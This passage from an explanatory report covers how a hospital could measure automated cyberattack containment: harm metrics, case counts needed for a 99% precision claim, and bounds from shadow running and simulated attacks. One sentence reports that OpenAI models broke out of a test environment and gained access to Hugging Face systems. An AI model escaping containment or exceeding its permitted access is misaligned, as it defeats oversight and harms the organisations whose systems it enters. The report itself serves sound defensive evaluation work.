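| Added delay | Time from the first true alert to containment | Replays with the original arrival times |
| Service hours lost | Hours of wrongful containment, multiplied by the wards or people affected | Estimates from the wrong containments |

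The hospital should count each wrong containment separately, because a measure like OpenSec's share of episodes with a mistake doesn't distinguish one mistake from five in the same episode. It should report the longest delays as well as the median, because a few late logs could matter more than a typical wait of two seconds. Hours of lost service show which mistakes do the most harm. If one laptop is wrongly isolated for four hours, one person loses four hours of service, while wrongly isolating the records server for 30 minutes loses 12 wards a total of six hours.

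### How many cases a claim of 99% precision needs

Suppose the hospital wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that at least 99% of its containments are correct. If it finds no mistakes, it needs *n* cases such that

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gives 299 correct containments in a row. If one containment was wrong, it needs 473 cases, and if two were wrong, 628. The cases must also be unrelated. Three hundred laptops that the software isolates during one outbreak are closer to a single case.

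Even a rule with a true precision of 99.5% would probably fail this test, because it has only about a 22% chance of getting 299 cases right in a row.

The larger problem is that 299 correct containments require 299 real attacks. The Illinois computing centre had about one successful attack every four months, so it would take about a century to collect that many. Simulated attacks cannot replace real ones, because the hospital could then raise its measured precision just by ordering more of them. A vendor such as Microsoft can combine cases from many customers, but the precision measured across all of them may not apply to one hospital's network.

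The threshold for the decision about the records server is 40%, not 99%, so four correct containments in a row, or five out of six, would be enough to support a claim that precision is above it. Even that many would be hard to collect if real attacks on the server are rare.

A hospital can learn more quickly how often the rule goes wrong. If the rule runs for a year with its automated response turned off and would never have wrongly isolated the records server, the 95% upper bound is about three wrong isolations a year. At 30 minutes each, that bound amounts to an hour and a half a year without records, which managers can compare with the harm of an attack even if they don't know the rule's precision. The bound assumes that the coming year will resemble the last, so it doesn't cover a faulty update of a kind the hospital hasn't seen.

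Simulated attacks can provide a similar bound on misses. If testers carry out 30 varied attacks and the rule responds to all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is about 10%. This bound applies only to attacks like those the testers chose.

The hospital could then let the rule act on laptops first and on the records server later. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) similarly advised organisations to give AI agents more autonomy only as their confidence and safeguards improve. It issued this advice in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and gained access to systems at Hugging Face, an AI company.

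Addington recommends replaying archived cases before any new version of a policy takes effect. The same should apply when a vendor updates a sensor. An update can lower confidence, because a year of results with the old version of sensor B may be a poor guide to how the new one performs.
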